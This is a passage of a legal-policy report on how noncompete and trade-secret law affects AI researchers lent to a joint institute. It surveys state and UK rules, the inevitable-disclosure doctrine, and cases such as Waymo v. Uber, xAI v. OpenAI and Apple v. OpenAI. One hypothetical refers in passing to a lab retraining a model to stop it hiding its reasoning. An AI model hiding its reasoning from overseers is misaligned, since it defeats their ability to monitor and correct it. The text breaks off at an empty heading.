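Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, is about to adopt a rule much like California's. Its present law bans noncompetes for employees who earn less than $126,858.83 in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026). The law also presumes that a noncompete longer than 18 months is too long, as Fennemore explains. Most frontier researchers earn well above the earnings threshold, so a noncompete can still bind them.

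Washington State will void nearly all noncompetes on June 30, 2027, old and new, whatever the worker's pay, under a law the governor signed in March 2026, as Akin's *Washington State Enacts Near-Total Ban on Non-Compete Agreements* (2026) reports. The law also covers terms that make a worker forfeit money for joining a competitor, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). Lawsuits filed before the deadline stay under the old law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noncompete Saga Continues*, so employers have a reason to sue early. If a Seattle researcher with a valid noncompete began a twelve-month secondment in January 2027, the noncompete could be void by the time they returned.

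New York has no general ban on noncompetes. Its courts enforce a noncompete if it is no broader than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, does not impose undue hardship on the worker, and does not harm the public. The governor vetoed a broad ban in 2023. In June 2025 the state Senate passed a narrower one, for employees who earn less than $500,000 a year, but it still needed the approval of the Assembly and the governor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Completes Strategy Pivot*. The narrower ban would not cover the highly paid researchers whom labs most want to keep.

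Florida has moved in the opposite direction. A 2025 statute, the CHOICE Act, allows noncompetes of up to four years for employees who earn more than twice the average wage in the relevant county, if the employer follows certain steps, such as giving them seven days to consider the agreement. It also allows up to four years of garden leave on base salary. Most secrets about how to train a model stop being useful in less than four years. If the employer asks, a judge must grant a preliminary injunction without the usual requirement that the employer show it is likely to win, and the worker then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the injunction should be lifted. Florida has few frontier researchers, but the act can cover people who work there for a lab based elsewhere.

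A secondment does not usually shorten a noncompete, but in New York it might make a long one harder to justify. A researcher who has spent a year at an institute, away from Lab A's training runs, knows less about Lab A's current methods than a colleague who stayed. She may have learned a lot about Labs B and C, but Lab A has no legitimate interest in protecting their secrets.

### Britain and Google DeepMind

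English courts also treat a noncompete as void unless it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. If it goes slightly too far, they can sometimes delete the excessive words and enforce the rest. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), a recruitment firm's six-month noncompete would have stopped a former executive from owning even a few shares in a competitor. The UK Supreme Court removed the words that barred shareholding and upheld the rest, whereas in California the whole restriction would have been void.

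London-based Google DeepMind has used this freedom. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had six-month noncompetes, that some senior researchers had year-long ones, and that the company paid some of them while they waited. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair about how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. He had an interest in the matter because he was trying to recruit AI researchers himself. Google told Business Insider that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

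Pay removes much of the financial hardship, but AI research moves quickly, and in a year a researcher can lose touch with the best current methods. A competitor also may not hold a job open for her that long. DeepMind wants the delay because what she knows will be worth less to a rival by the time she arrives.

British governments have considered reforming noncompetes but have not settled on a rule. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed to limit them to three months, but it lost office before passing a law. Its Labour successor published a working paper in November 2025 whose options included a limit on length, a ban for lower-paid workers and a complete ban. The 2023 proposal would not have restricted paid notice periods or garden leave. Under a similar reform, a lab could replace a one-year noncompete with a longer notice period, but it would have to pay the researcher's salary for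 that year.

### One institute, several laws

Suppose the San Francisco institute has one researcher from Lab A in California, one from Lab C's New York office and one from Lab B's London office. They do the same work, but Lab C could hire Lab A's researcher at once, while Lab A might have to wait a year to hire either of the others. Lab A cannot impose the same delay by giving its own researcher a noncompete, because California would void it.

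The members could instead agree not to enforce noncompetes against anyone they have lent. Labs B and C would then lose a protection they have at home, and they might respond by sending less senior people. A narrower agreement would let any seconded researcher join the institute permanently. Without such an agreement, a home firm could argue that the institute is a competitor, especially if it tests models for a fee.

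If the London researcher gave notice in the middle of a project, her contract might let Lab B recall her and put her on garden leave, and her colleagues might then be unable to consult her for months. If Lab A's researcher resigned, the institute could hire her the next day. The institute should therefore not let a critical test depend on one person with a long notice period.

It is also sometimes unclear which jurisdiction's law applies. Even the FTC's national rule left that question to the courts. American judges usually apply the law that a contract names, unless doing so would violate a fundamental policy of a state with a greater interest in the dispute. In Britain, an employee keeps the protection of the law of the country where she habitually works, and a temporary posting abroad does not change which country that is. An English judge would therefore probably apply English law to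 the London researcher's noncompete, even after she had spent a year in San Francisco. A California judge could hold the same clause void under the state's 2024 legislation, which applies regardless of where the employee signed. Her freedom to join Lab A could therefore depend on whether she stayed in California or returned to London first.

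## The inevitable-disclosure doctrine

Under the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, a lab without an enforceable noncompete can sometimes still ask a judge to bar a former employee from a new job. The lab must show that she could not do the job without using its trade secrets, but it does not have to show that she has taken anything. California's courts reject the doctrine, but some other states accept it. The doctrine matters for secondments because its premise, that people cannot set aside what they know, applies equally to a researcher returning from a joint body and to one who resigns.

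### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has three premises:

1. The worker knows specific secrets of her old employer, beyond the general skills of her trade.
2. Her new job requires decisions about the same matters.
3. Nobody can set such knowledge aside when making those decisions.

The conclusion is that a court may restrict the new job before she has done anything wrong.

Employers often struggle to specify which secrets they mean, and a judge then cannot tell whether the employer is trying to protect secrets or to keep a skilled employee.

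Similar jobs do not always involve the same decisions. Two companies may solve a problem so differently that one's secrets are useless to the other. A federal judge in Michigan found disclosure avoidable for that reason in 1999. Lab A's classifier settings, for instance, might be worthless on a model with a different design.

The claim about memory is partly right. As early as 1911, a New York court remarked that judges cannot make a man who changes employers wipe his memory clean. But a researcher can keep a secret from her colleagues more easily than she can keep it from influencing her own work, as with knowledge of failed experiments. Despite the doctrine's name, the claim is therefore much more plausible about using a secret than about disclosing one.

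Even if all three premises are true, a judge could forbid her to use the secrets but let her take the job. Supporters of the doctrine reply that nobody can police such an order when the secrets are in her head. Opponents answer that she never agreed to stay out of work, and that the employer could have asked her to agree.

### PepsiCo v. Redmond

The leading case is *PepsiCo, Inc. v. Redmond* (1995), a dispute in the sports-drink business. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld an order that kept a manager out of his new job for five and a half months.

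William Redmond had worked for PepsiCo's North American drinks division for ten years. By 1994 he ran its business in California, which brought in more than $500 million a year. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. PepsiCo had just launched a sports drink to challenge Quaker's Gatorade, which dominated the market. Donald Uzzi, who had left PepsiCo that year to run Gatorade, began trying to recruit Redmond in May.

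On November 8 Redmond accepted a written offer to become Gatorade's vice-president for field operations. Later that day he told PepsiCo's head of personnel that he had not yet accepted Quaker's offer, and he described a more senior job than the one he had taken. He told other colleagues he was leaning "60/40" towards accepting. He resigned two days later, and PepsiCo sued within a week.

The trial judge immediately issued a temporary restraining order, then withdrew it two days later because PepsiCo's fears were still speculative. At a fuller hearing, PepsiCo showed that Redmond knew its three-year strategy, its 1995 operating plan, its pricing, and the markets where it planned to spend extra money against competitors. He also knew about a delivery system it was testing in California. PepsiCo mainly feared that Quaker would anticipate its moves rather than copy them. The appeals court compared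 PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team and taken the playbook with him.

Redmond and Quaker had reasonable answers. Redmond had promised Quaker not to reveal other companies' confidential information, and he offered to consult its lawyers and stay out of any decision that might involve PepsiCo's secrets. His first task would be to combine the distribution of Gatorade and Snapple, another Quaker brand, and Quaker distributed its drinks quite differently from PepsiCo. But Quaker had barely begun to plan that work, so Redmond would have shaped it himself.

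Redmond's lack of candour counted heavily against him. The trial judge found that he had been evasive and had sometimes lied, and so could not be trusted with only his own word as a safeguard. The Seventh Circuit was less sure, suggesting that he might only have been trying to strengthen his negotiating position and that Uzzi might have recruited PepsiCo's people because they were good. It nevertheless deferred to the trial judge, who had heard the witnesses. He had copied most of his opinion from PepsiCo's draft, including its typing errors, but had made the findings about candour himself.

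The order of December 15, 1994 barred Redmond from his new job through May 1995 and permanently barred him from using or disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The Seventh Circuit affirmed it on May 11, 1995, less than three weeks before the job ban ended. The judges said Redmond's objection to the order's breadth would have been stronger if the job ban had been permanent. The short ban suited the secrets, which were largely plans for one year.

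In *PepsiCo*, the Seventh Circuit relied on both Redmond's detailed knowledge of current plans and the trial judge's distrust of him, so an honest employee with the same knowledge might have won. The court also reaffirmed its earlier ruling that taking a similar position at a competitor does not by itself make misuse inevitable. Employers cite the decision more broadly, for the proposition that knowledge plus a similar job is enough.

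### Why California rejected the doctrine

Seven years later, the California Court of Appeal faced nearly the same facts in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (2002). Douglas Whyte was vice-president of sales at Schlage, a lock maker that made 38% of its sales through Home Depot. On June 3, 2000, he accepted the equivalent job at Schlage's competitor, Kwikset. Two days later he represented Schlage in confidential meetings with Home Depot, and he did not resign until June 14. He too had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete.

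Schlage accused him of stealing documents, which he denied. When a judge ordered him to return any secret information, he handed over a garbage bag of shredded paper and a bag of destroyed computer disks. The appeals court had "serious concerns" about this, but it had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favour of the trial judge's decision to refuse an injunction. It therefore concluded that Schlage had not shown actual or threatened misappropriation, which left inevitable disclosure as the company's only remaining argument.

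The court rejected the doctrine, although it admitted that it could not distinguish the case from *PepsiCo* on the facts and that most courts to consider the doctrine had accepted some form of it. Its main objection was that a judge who applies the doctrine adds a noncompete to a contract the employee has already signed. The employer gets a promise without giving anything in return, and the employee has no chance to refuse it or ask for something in exchange. The judges did not think California's policy in favour of mobility settled the matter, because the state also protects trade secrets.

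Schlage had asked only that Whyte not sell door locks to Home Depot, and the court agreed that this looked narrowly tailored. It still refused to impose a restriction, "however restricted in scope", that the two sides had not negotiated. A California court would therefore be no more likely to grant Lab A a modest restriction than a complete ban on working for Lab B.

The objection about timing is persuasive for ordinary employees but less so for senior ones. A vice-president who knows a company's prices can expect trouble if he joins its closest competitor, and he could negotiate over that risk when he is hired. In California, though, a statute voids ordinary noncompetes, so a judge who imposed the same restraint afterwards would be giving the employer something it could not lawfully have obtained by contract.

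### Threatened misappropriation

California courts can still enjoin threatened misappropriation before a secret is disclosed. *FLIR Systems, Inc. v. Parrish* (2009) explains how threatened misappropriation differs from inevitable disclosure.

FLIR, an infrared camera maker, had bought a company called Indigo for about $185 million. Two of Indigo's former owners, William Parrish and Timothy Fitzgibbons, stayed on for a while and then left to mass-produce microbolometers, the heat sensors inside such cameras. They planned to license technology from Raytheon, a defence company. FLIR sued in June 2006, arguing that they could not meet their schedule without using its secrets. Raytheon ended the licensing talks when it learned of the lawsuit, and the two men abandoned the business that August. FLIR still went to trial, seeking a permanent injunction.

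The trial judge found no threat and ordered FLIR and Indigo to pay the men more than $1.6 million in legal fees and costs for suing in bad faith. The Court of Appeal affirmed. It defined threatened misappropriation as a defendant's threat to misuse secrets, shown by words or conduct, where the evidence points to imminent misuse. Merely possessing a secret is not enough, but possession combined with earlier misuse can be, according to a 2008 decision that the court cited.

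Parrish had copied an Indigo database to a portable drive before he left. He said that the office network was slow and he wanted to work at home. The links in the copy were broken, and he destroyed the drive before FLIR sued. The judges did not regard the copying as a threat, because nobody had shown that he used the data improperly.

FLIR's own witnesses damaged its case. Its managers called the two men trustworthy, and its chief executive testified that the company could not tolerate a direct competitive threat from them. Its experts conceded that they knew of no valid scientific method for predicting whether someone will misuse a secret. That concession is a problem for the inevitable-disclosure doctrine in any state, because the doctrine depends on such a prediction.

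Under this test, Lab A could probably get an injunction if its researcher had emailed the training-data recipe to herself and then offered it to Lab B, but it could not get one by showing only that she remembers the recipe and that Lab B would find it useful. Still, the fee award came too late to save the start-up, and a weak lawsuit could do the same harm to a small institute that depends on one partner or funder.

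### The federal compromise

The DTSA sets limits on injunctions against threatened misappropriation. The limits appear in section 1836(b)(3)(A) of title 18, in the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*:

- The order may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship".
- Any conditions that it places on the employment must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".
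- It may not otherwise conflict with a state law that prohibits restraints on practising a lawful profession, trade or business.

Under the DTSA, a judge therefore could not have barred Redmond from working at Quaker. The judge might have let him start work but kept him away from pricing until PepsiCo's plans for the year were out of date. PepsiCo would have had to justify even that restriction with evidence such as his false statements, because what he knew would not have been enough on its own.

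The statute does not specify how restrictive conditions on employment may be. If a judge let a researcher join Lab B but barred her from every project that involved training models, she would have a job in name only. She could argue that such an order in substance prevents the employment relationship, but the text does not clearly settle the point.

Employers can also avoid the federal limits, because section 1838 leaves state remedies in place. A company in Illinois can sue under both the DTSA and the Illinois act and ask for a job ban under the Illinois act. As the law blog Written Description points out, Congress left each state to decide whether to keep the doctrine.

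### Which states accept it

There is no clear list of the states that accept the inevitable-disclosure doctrine. In its strict form, the doctrine lets a judge bar someone from a job because they would inevitably misuse a trade secret there, even if they have not yet done so. Dogan and Slater (2023), in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, found that courts in only a handful of states had truly adopted this form, and that only two states had firmly rejected the doctrine. In most other states, courts had either not addressed it or had discussed it in confusing terms. Many judges mention inevitable disclosure only to support an existing noncompete or to justify an order against using a secret.

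Illinois most clearly accepts the doctrine, since its appeals court followed *PepsiCo* in 2000. Courts in Delaware and Pennsylvania have also ruled in its favour, and researchers who classify state rulings have counted Utah, Iowa and Washington as accepting it. An Ohio court used the doctrine in 2000 to help enforce a noncompete against a manager who left Procter & Gamble for another maker of hair products. California rejects the doctrine, as does Maryland under a 2004 ruling. Courts in Florida, Michigan and Texas accepted it and then turned against it between 2001 and 2003.

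New York's position is less clear, which matters for a researcher from Lab C's office there. A state court recognised the idea of inevitable disclosure in 1919, but by 2000 two federal judges in New York had refused to treat a confidentiality agreement as a noncompete.

Washington State's ban on noncompetes takes effect in June 2027, and employers there may then turn to the inevitable-disclosure doctrine instead. Dogan and Slater warn that the doctrine could undermine such reforms, and they urge lawmakers who restrict noncompetes to reject it too.

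### What happens when courts change their minds

Courts accepted or rejected the doctrine at different times, so economists can treat their rulings as a natural experiment. As in the Michigan study of noncompetes, they use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in affected states with the change elsewhere.

The doctrine seems to reduce movement between employers. Png and Samila, in *Trade Secrets Law and Engineer/Scientist Mobility*, found that engineers and scientists moved between employers within a state 15% more where a court had ruled against the doctrine. Klasa, Ortiz-Molina and colleagues (2015), in *Protection of trade secrets and capital structure decisions*, found that where courts accepted it, workers likely to know their firm's secrets moved to rivals markedly less often.

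Klasa and colleagues mainly studied how firms borrow. A company that might lose its secrets to a competitor has reason to keep its debts low, so that it can raise money quickly if it has to fight back. They used 134,428 annual observations of listed American firms from 1977 to 2011, covering sixteen rulings for the doctrine and three reversals. After a state accepted the doctrine, its firms' debt ratios rose by about 5.6%, the interest margins on their bank loans fell by 5.7%, and they gained market share. Lenders and managers evidently believed that the doctrine protected something valuable. But the firms did not spend more on research, which counts against the argument that they would invest more in new ideas if their staff could not take those ideas to competitors.

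Inventors seem to have produced less after their state accepted the doctrine. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) followed 353,889 American inventors who patented between 1976 and 2003. It counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. This measure fell by 4–6% over the few years after acceptance. Rulings against the doctrine made no detectable difference, perhaps because they usually left the law as it was.

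As in the research on noncompetes, part of that fall may reflect more secrecy rather than less invention. Contigiani and colleagues accept that secrecy explains some of the fall but not all of it. Their results fit better with a loss of motivation than with the popular theory that inventors do worse because fewer people and ideas circulate, for which they found little support. An inventor who cannot easily move has less reason to impress other employers. If so, a researcher at a joint body might stay motivated even under strict law, because several labs can see her work.

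These numbers are uncertain because researchers classify the court decisions differently. Klasa's team counts Massachusetts, New Jersey and North Carolina as having accepted the doctrine, while Contigiani's team counts all three as having rejected it. If scholars reading the opinions cannot agree, inventors and managers at the time may not have known the rule either. The direction of the effect on mobility is fairly credible, since it is the same in both studies that measure it, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

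The doctrine may also encourage lawsuits. *Can You Keep a Secret*, a study of court filings, found that noncompete and trade-secret claims both rose where courts endorsed the doctrine.

### Lending a researcher with her employer's consent

The doctrine fits poorly when Lab A sends its researcher to the institute. She knows specific secrets and will work on the same problems as before. But Lab A has consented to at least some of what she will do, and what it permits is not misappropriation. If her work at the institute will inevitably draw on her knowledge of the classifier, Lab A must have expected that when it assigned her.

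Lab A might still fear that she would end up revealing its training-data recipe over a year of conversations about model training. But it can call her back, and a judge would ask why it could no longer tolerate in June a risk it had accepted in January.

The doctrine becomes more relevant if she resigns halfway through and joins the institute permanently. Lab A's consent would probably end, at least for anything new. Courts that apply the doctrine consider how similar the two jobs are, how closely the employers compete, the new employer's safeguards against misuse, and the worker's honesty. The jobs would be identical, but the institute sells no models. Lab A would have to argue that the institute is a channel to Labs B and C, and its case would be weak if it had accepted the institute's safeguards while she was on loan.

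### Going home with a rival's secrets

The three premises fit her return much better. Suppose that during her year at the institute, a colleague from Lab B explains, under the institute's confidentiality rules, how Lab B changed its training to stop a model hiding its reasoning. She then goes back to her old team at Lab A, which is working on the same problem. She knows a specific secret, she will make decisions on the same subject for a direct competitor of Lab B, and she cannot forget what she heard.

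Lab B never employed her, but it could sue because the institute's rules gave her a duty to keep Lab B's secret. An injunction would still face serious objections. PepsiCo had to tell Redmond its plans so that he could do his job, whereas Lab B chose to explain its method to someone it knew would return to a competitor. It could have withheld the details or negotiated terms for her return beforehand. The objection in *Whyte* to restraints imposed after the fact is therefore particularly strong here, because Lab B had lawyers and a year's notice. An injunction would also burden a researcher who had only gone where her employer sent her.

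In California, Lab B would need evidence of a threat, such as messages in which she passed its methods to her old team during the secondment. Her memory and her job title would not be enough, and after *FLIR* a court could order Lab B to pay her legal fees if it based its claim only on them.

The DTSA's limits protect her less clearly, because they forbid an order that stops a person "entering into" employment, and she has been employed by Lab A all along. Lab B could argue that Congress protected only people who change jobs. A judge would probably reject that reading because it would give an employee who stayed less protection than one who quit. In California, the DTSA's clause on state law would also help her.

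The risk is greater in a state that accepts the doctrine. If her team were in Pennsylvania, a judge might follow a 1982 case about industrial gases, which Klasa and colleagues describe. A manager had left Air Products for a competitor. The court let him keep the new job but barred him from working on on-site gas delivery, the business he had run for Air Products. A similar order could let the researcher keep her job at Lab A but bar her from one training project until Lab B's secret had lost its value. Lab A could make such an order less likely by voluntarily keeping her off that project.

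A returning researcher's own conduct would probably matter most. Redmond lost partly because he had misled people about where he was going. Everyone knows from the start where the researcher will return and when, so a judge has less reason to distrust her, unless she hides notes or lies about what she has told her old team.

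## When the organisation that receives a researcher is liable

The institute and the other labs also take a legal risk when they accept Lab A's researcher. They never signed her confidentiality agreement, so Lab A would have to sue them under the trade-secret statutes. Its chances of winning would depend mostly on what they knew and what they did. Three disputes between technology companies show how much a court is likely to require on each point, and a fourth may soon show more.

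### Two routes to liability

An organisation's liability for misappropriation, like an individual's, depends on whether it knew or had reason to know of someone else's breach. An organisation that saw clear warning signs and chose not to ask has "reason to know". Both the DTSA and California's statute also treat inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy as an improper means. A company that persuades a rival's engineer to describe a secret design can therefore be liable even if nobody copied a file.

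Employers are also generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and many courts apply that rule to trade secrets. The rule rarely makes a new employer liable when an engineer copies files as he leaves his old company, because he is not yet working for the new one, but it can if he uses the files in his new job.

A secondment blurs that distinction, because the researcher works for Lab A and the institute at the same time. Suppose she copies a file from Lab A's servers to finish an institute project. Lab A could argue that she took it in the course of her work for the institute. The institute would reply that Lab A still employed her and had given her access to the servers. Under California's rules on lent workers, a court would look closely at who controlled the task.

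An organisation can use a secret without selling anything made with it. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, counts relying on a secret to speed up one's own research as use. An institute that designed a test around Lab A's training change could be using the secret, and it would be disclosing the secret if it explained the change in a report to its members.

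### Waymo v. Uber

In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files. He resigned the following month and founded a company, Otto, which Uber bought later in 2016. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo. A supplier then accidentally copied Waymo into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo thought the board looked like its own and sued Uber in February 2017.

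Uber's own records were a serious problem for it. Before completing the purchase, it had hired forensic investigators to examine the devices of Levandowski and some of his colleagues. They reported that he still had Google material, but Uber went ahead with the purchase. It had also agreed to protect him against some of the claims Google might bring.

Judge William Alsup granted a preliminary injunction in May 2017. He found strong evidence that Levandowski had taken the files and that Uber knew, or should have known, that he had them when it hired him. Alsup also thought some of the information had probably reached Uber's lidar team. But Waymo had traced few of its claimed secrets into Uber's devices. Like 3M in the tape-recorder case, it had also claimed general approaches that followed from well-known physics, and Alsup criticised it for this.

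The injunction let Uber continue developing lidar, but on strict terms:

- Uber had to take Levandowski off all lidar work and keep him from discussing it with colleagues.
- It had to stop anyone from using the downloaded files, and return them.
- It had to identify everyone who had seen or heard any part of them.
- It had to compile a log of every conversation, meeting and message in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to its staff or suppliers.

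The last two terms would be especially hard for an institute to meet. Its researchers talk to one another all day, and a log of those conversations would contain the secrets of Labs B and C as well as Lab A's. A judge could let only outside lawyers see the log, but Labs B and C might still recall their staff.

Uber dismissed Levandowski that month, after he declined to cooperate with its investigation. The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled on its fifth day, before the jury had decided whether any of Waymo's secrets had reached Uber. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but said he did not believe any had. Under the settlement, Uber gave Waymo about 0.34% of its shares, then worth roughly $245 million, and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software.

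Alsup had also referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019. He pleaded guilty to one, over a spreadsheet that tracked the project's progress, and Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the federal criminal statute can apply to an organisation that receives a secret it knows was stolen and intends to profit from it.

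Waymo got its injunction largely because it could prove that the files had been taken and that Uber had been warned. It needed much less proof that Uber had used them. Uber's forensic check is an awkward precedent for careful employers, because a check helps an organisation that acts on the findings, but if the organisation doesn't act, the check becomes evidence that it knew about the problem.

### xAI v. Li and xAI v. OpenAI

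xAI's lawsuits concern AI research directly. In September 2025, the month after it sued Xuechen Li for allegedly copying its files, it also sued OpenAI, and pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) answered that xAI had not accused OpenAI itself of acquiring, using or even knowing about any secret.

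Judge Rita Lin agreed, and dismissed the case on February 24, 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in the Daily Journal. xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees, but it had sued only OpenAI. It had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the employees used stolen information once they worked at OpenAI. One of them allegedly still had xAI's information. But Lin had already warned, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*, that inferring use from this would come within "a hair's breadth" of punishing mere possession.

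Lin gave xAI three weeks to amend its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence, but she refused because the company should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

By the end, xAI's case had narrowed to one allegation, that Li had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him and revealed how xAI trained its Grok 4 model in the later stages, after the model had learned from a large body of text. On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend. The trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler analyses the decision in *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, on the website of her law firm, Beck Reed Riden.

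xAI could not show that OpenAI had reason to know that Li was revealing secrets. It relied on a slide marked "confidential", which Li had allegedly displayed or read aloud. OpenAI's engineers might have thought the word referred to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment process confidential. Even if they realised that it referred to xAI's information, they might not have realised that the information was a trade secret. Federal courts in California require a plaintiff to allege facts that tend to rule out an innocent explanation that is equally plausible, and xAI had alleged none.

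Lin also held that a company does not "acquire" a secret by passively receiving it. This follows a 2010 California decision, *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel*, in which the court reasoned that nobody acquires a thing inadvertently. OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects and considered where he would fit best, which Lin called routine parts of hiring. She reasoned that if such questions counted as inducement, employers could be sued whenever they asked candidates about earlier work (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

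The rule on passive receipt makes sense because someone who hears a secret without asking for it cannot unhear it. But the rule covers only receipt. If OpenAI's engineers had realised what Li was showing them and then trained a model with it, they would have used the secret, and xAI could have sued over that use.

Only an appeals court could revive a claim dismissed in this way. The dismissals did not decide xAI's separate case against Li. The 2025 restraining order against him was temporary and did not establish that he had stolen anything.

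In July 2026 OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees, arguing that xAI had brought the claim in bad faith. OpenAI said this was only part of what it had spent. The figure should alarm a small institute, because OpenAI won both times and the case never reached the expensive stage of exchanging documents. Even if a court later ordered the loser to reimburse it, the institute would have to pay its own legal fees first.

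### Californian employers that lost

California courts have ruled against new employers when the evidence was stronger. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* describes two recent cases.

In *Mattson Technology v. Applied Materials* (2023), an engineer emailed himself documents marked confidential before he left Applied Materials for Mattson. He made false statements in two exit interviews, and emails disappeared after Applied Materials sued. Seventeen departing employees had also wiped their company phones. The Court of Appeal upheld a preliminary injunction against both the engineer and Mattson.

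In *Applied Medical Distribution v. Jarrells* (2024), a departing employee saved files in a folder called "Good Stuff", uploaded them to his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. A jury found both him and the new employer liable, and the court issued a permanent injunction even though Applied Medical had not proved any damages. An institute could likewise be found liable and face an injunction even if it earned nothing from the information.

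Apple won the leading case favouring recipients, and OpenAI can now cite that decision against Apple. The start-up Hooked Media sued Apple for hiring its staff, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held that a plaintiff claiming improper acquisition must show some wrongful act, not just that the defendant possessed a competitor's information. The court added that allowing a claim against former employees merely for using their own knowledge in a new job would amount to imposing a noncompete after the fact.

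### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026. The other defendants are io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Tan. Tan is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The case concerns consumer devices, and a trial is due in July 2027. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations.

More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026). Hiring them was lawful in California, as the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), but he said OpenAI would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. Apple tries to show both in its complaint, along with active conduct by the new employer, which xAI could not allege.

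Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left in January 2026, found that a software bug still gave him access to Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. One compilation ran to more than a thousand pages. Because Liu was already on OpenAI's staff at the time of the alleged downloads, Apple can try to hold OpenAI responsible for them. Levandowski, by contrast, took his files while he still worked for Google.

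Apple says it found messages on its own computers in which Liu joked about the access. He also allegedly told a colleague still at Apple who was applying to OpenAI which confidential material to study before her interviews and how to copy files without alerting security.

**Instructions.** Tan allegedly used internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products, and told them to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell". OpenAI allegedly also asked for prototypes and design files. One candidate wrote that he hadn't known people could take such parts out of the office. If Apple proves these allegations, OpenAI would struggle to call the interviews routine, because candidates can demonstrate their skill without bringing an employer's unreleased hardware.

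**Use.** Apple alleges that OpenAI or io had one of Apple's suppliers carry out a secret metal-finishing process for it, after misleading the supplier into believing that Apple had agreed.

Apple later extended its accusations to at least eleven more employees. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) calls Apple's accusations about other former staff vague. OpenAI also says that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. A jury may have to weigh that instruction against the messages to candidates.

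OpenAI has published messages showing that Apple employees kept asking Liu for technical help after he left. In February a former colleague asked him to refresh his memory about a design, and in March someone in another exchange wrote "this is highly irregular" and asked to leave the conversation. The messages make Liu's continued contact with Apple's information look less suspicious, but they don't explain why he would have needed to download dozens of files for himself.

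The two companies also dispute what OpenAI knew before the lawsuit. The complaint states that Apple wrote to OpenAI in February and never got a reply. OpenAI says that Apple's lawyer confused two people's names, claimed a phone call that never happened, and did not raise the allegations now in the case. But the emails OpenAI published include one to its general counsel with a subject line about former Apple employees at OpenAI keeping confidential information. That email gave OpenAI poor notice of any claim against Liu or Tan, but it was at least a warning to look into the subject.

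### What the court has ordered so far

In August Apple asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from using the disputed information. OpenAI blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures", according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). This is partly a legal defence, because a careless owner can lose trade-secret protection. Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that on October 13 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken".

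At a hearing the next day, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less willing to let Apple inspect every device that held its secrets, calling that a "huge ask". OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, according to Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

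Those reports describe a voluntary agreement, but an Apple spokesperson said in November that the court had "ordered" OpenAI to stop using the information. The difference affects what happens if OpenAI uses the information anyway, because disobeying a court order is contempt. Neither account includes a finding that OpenAI stole anything.

Later in October the court also required OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Orders like these are costly for the receiving organisation even if it did nothing wrong.

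### OpenAI's counterclaims

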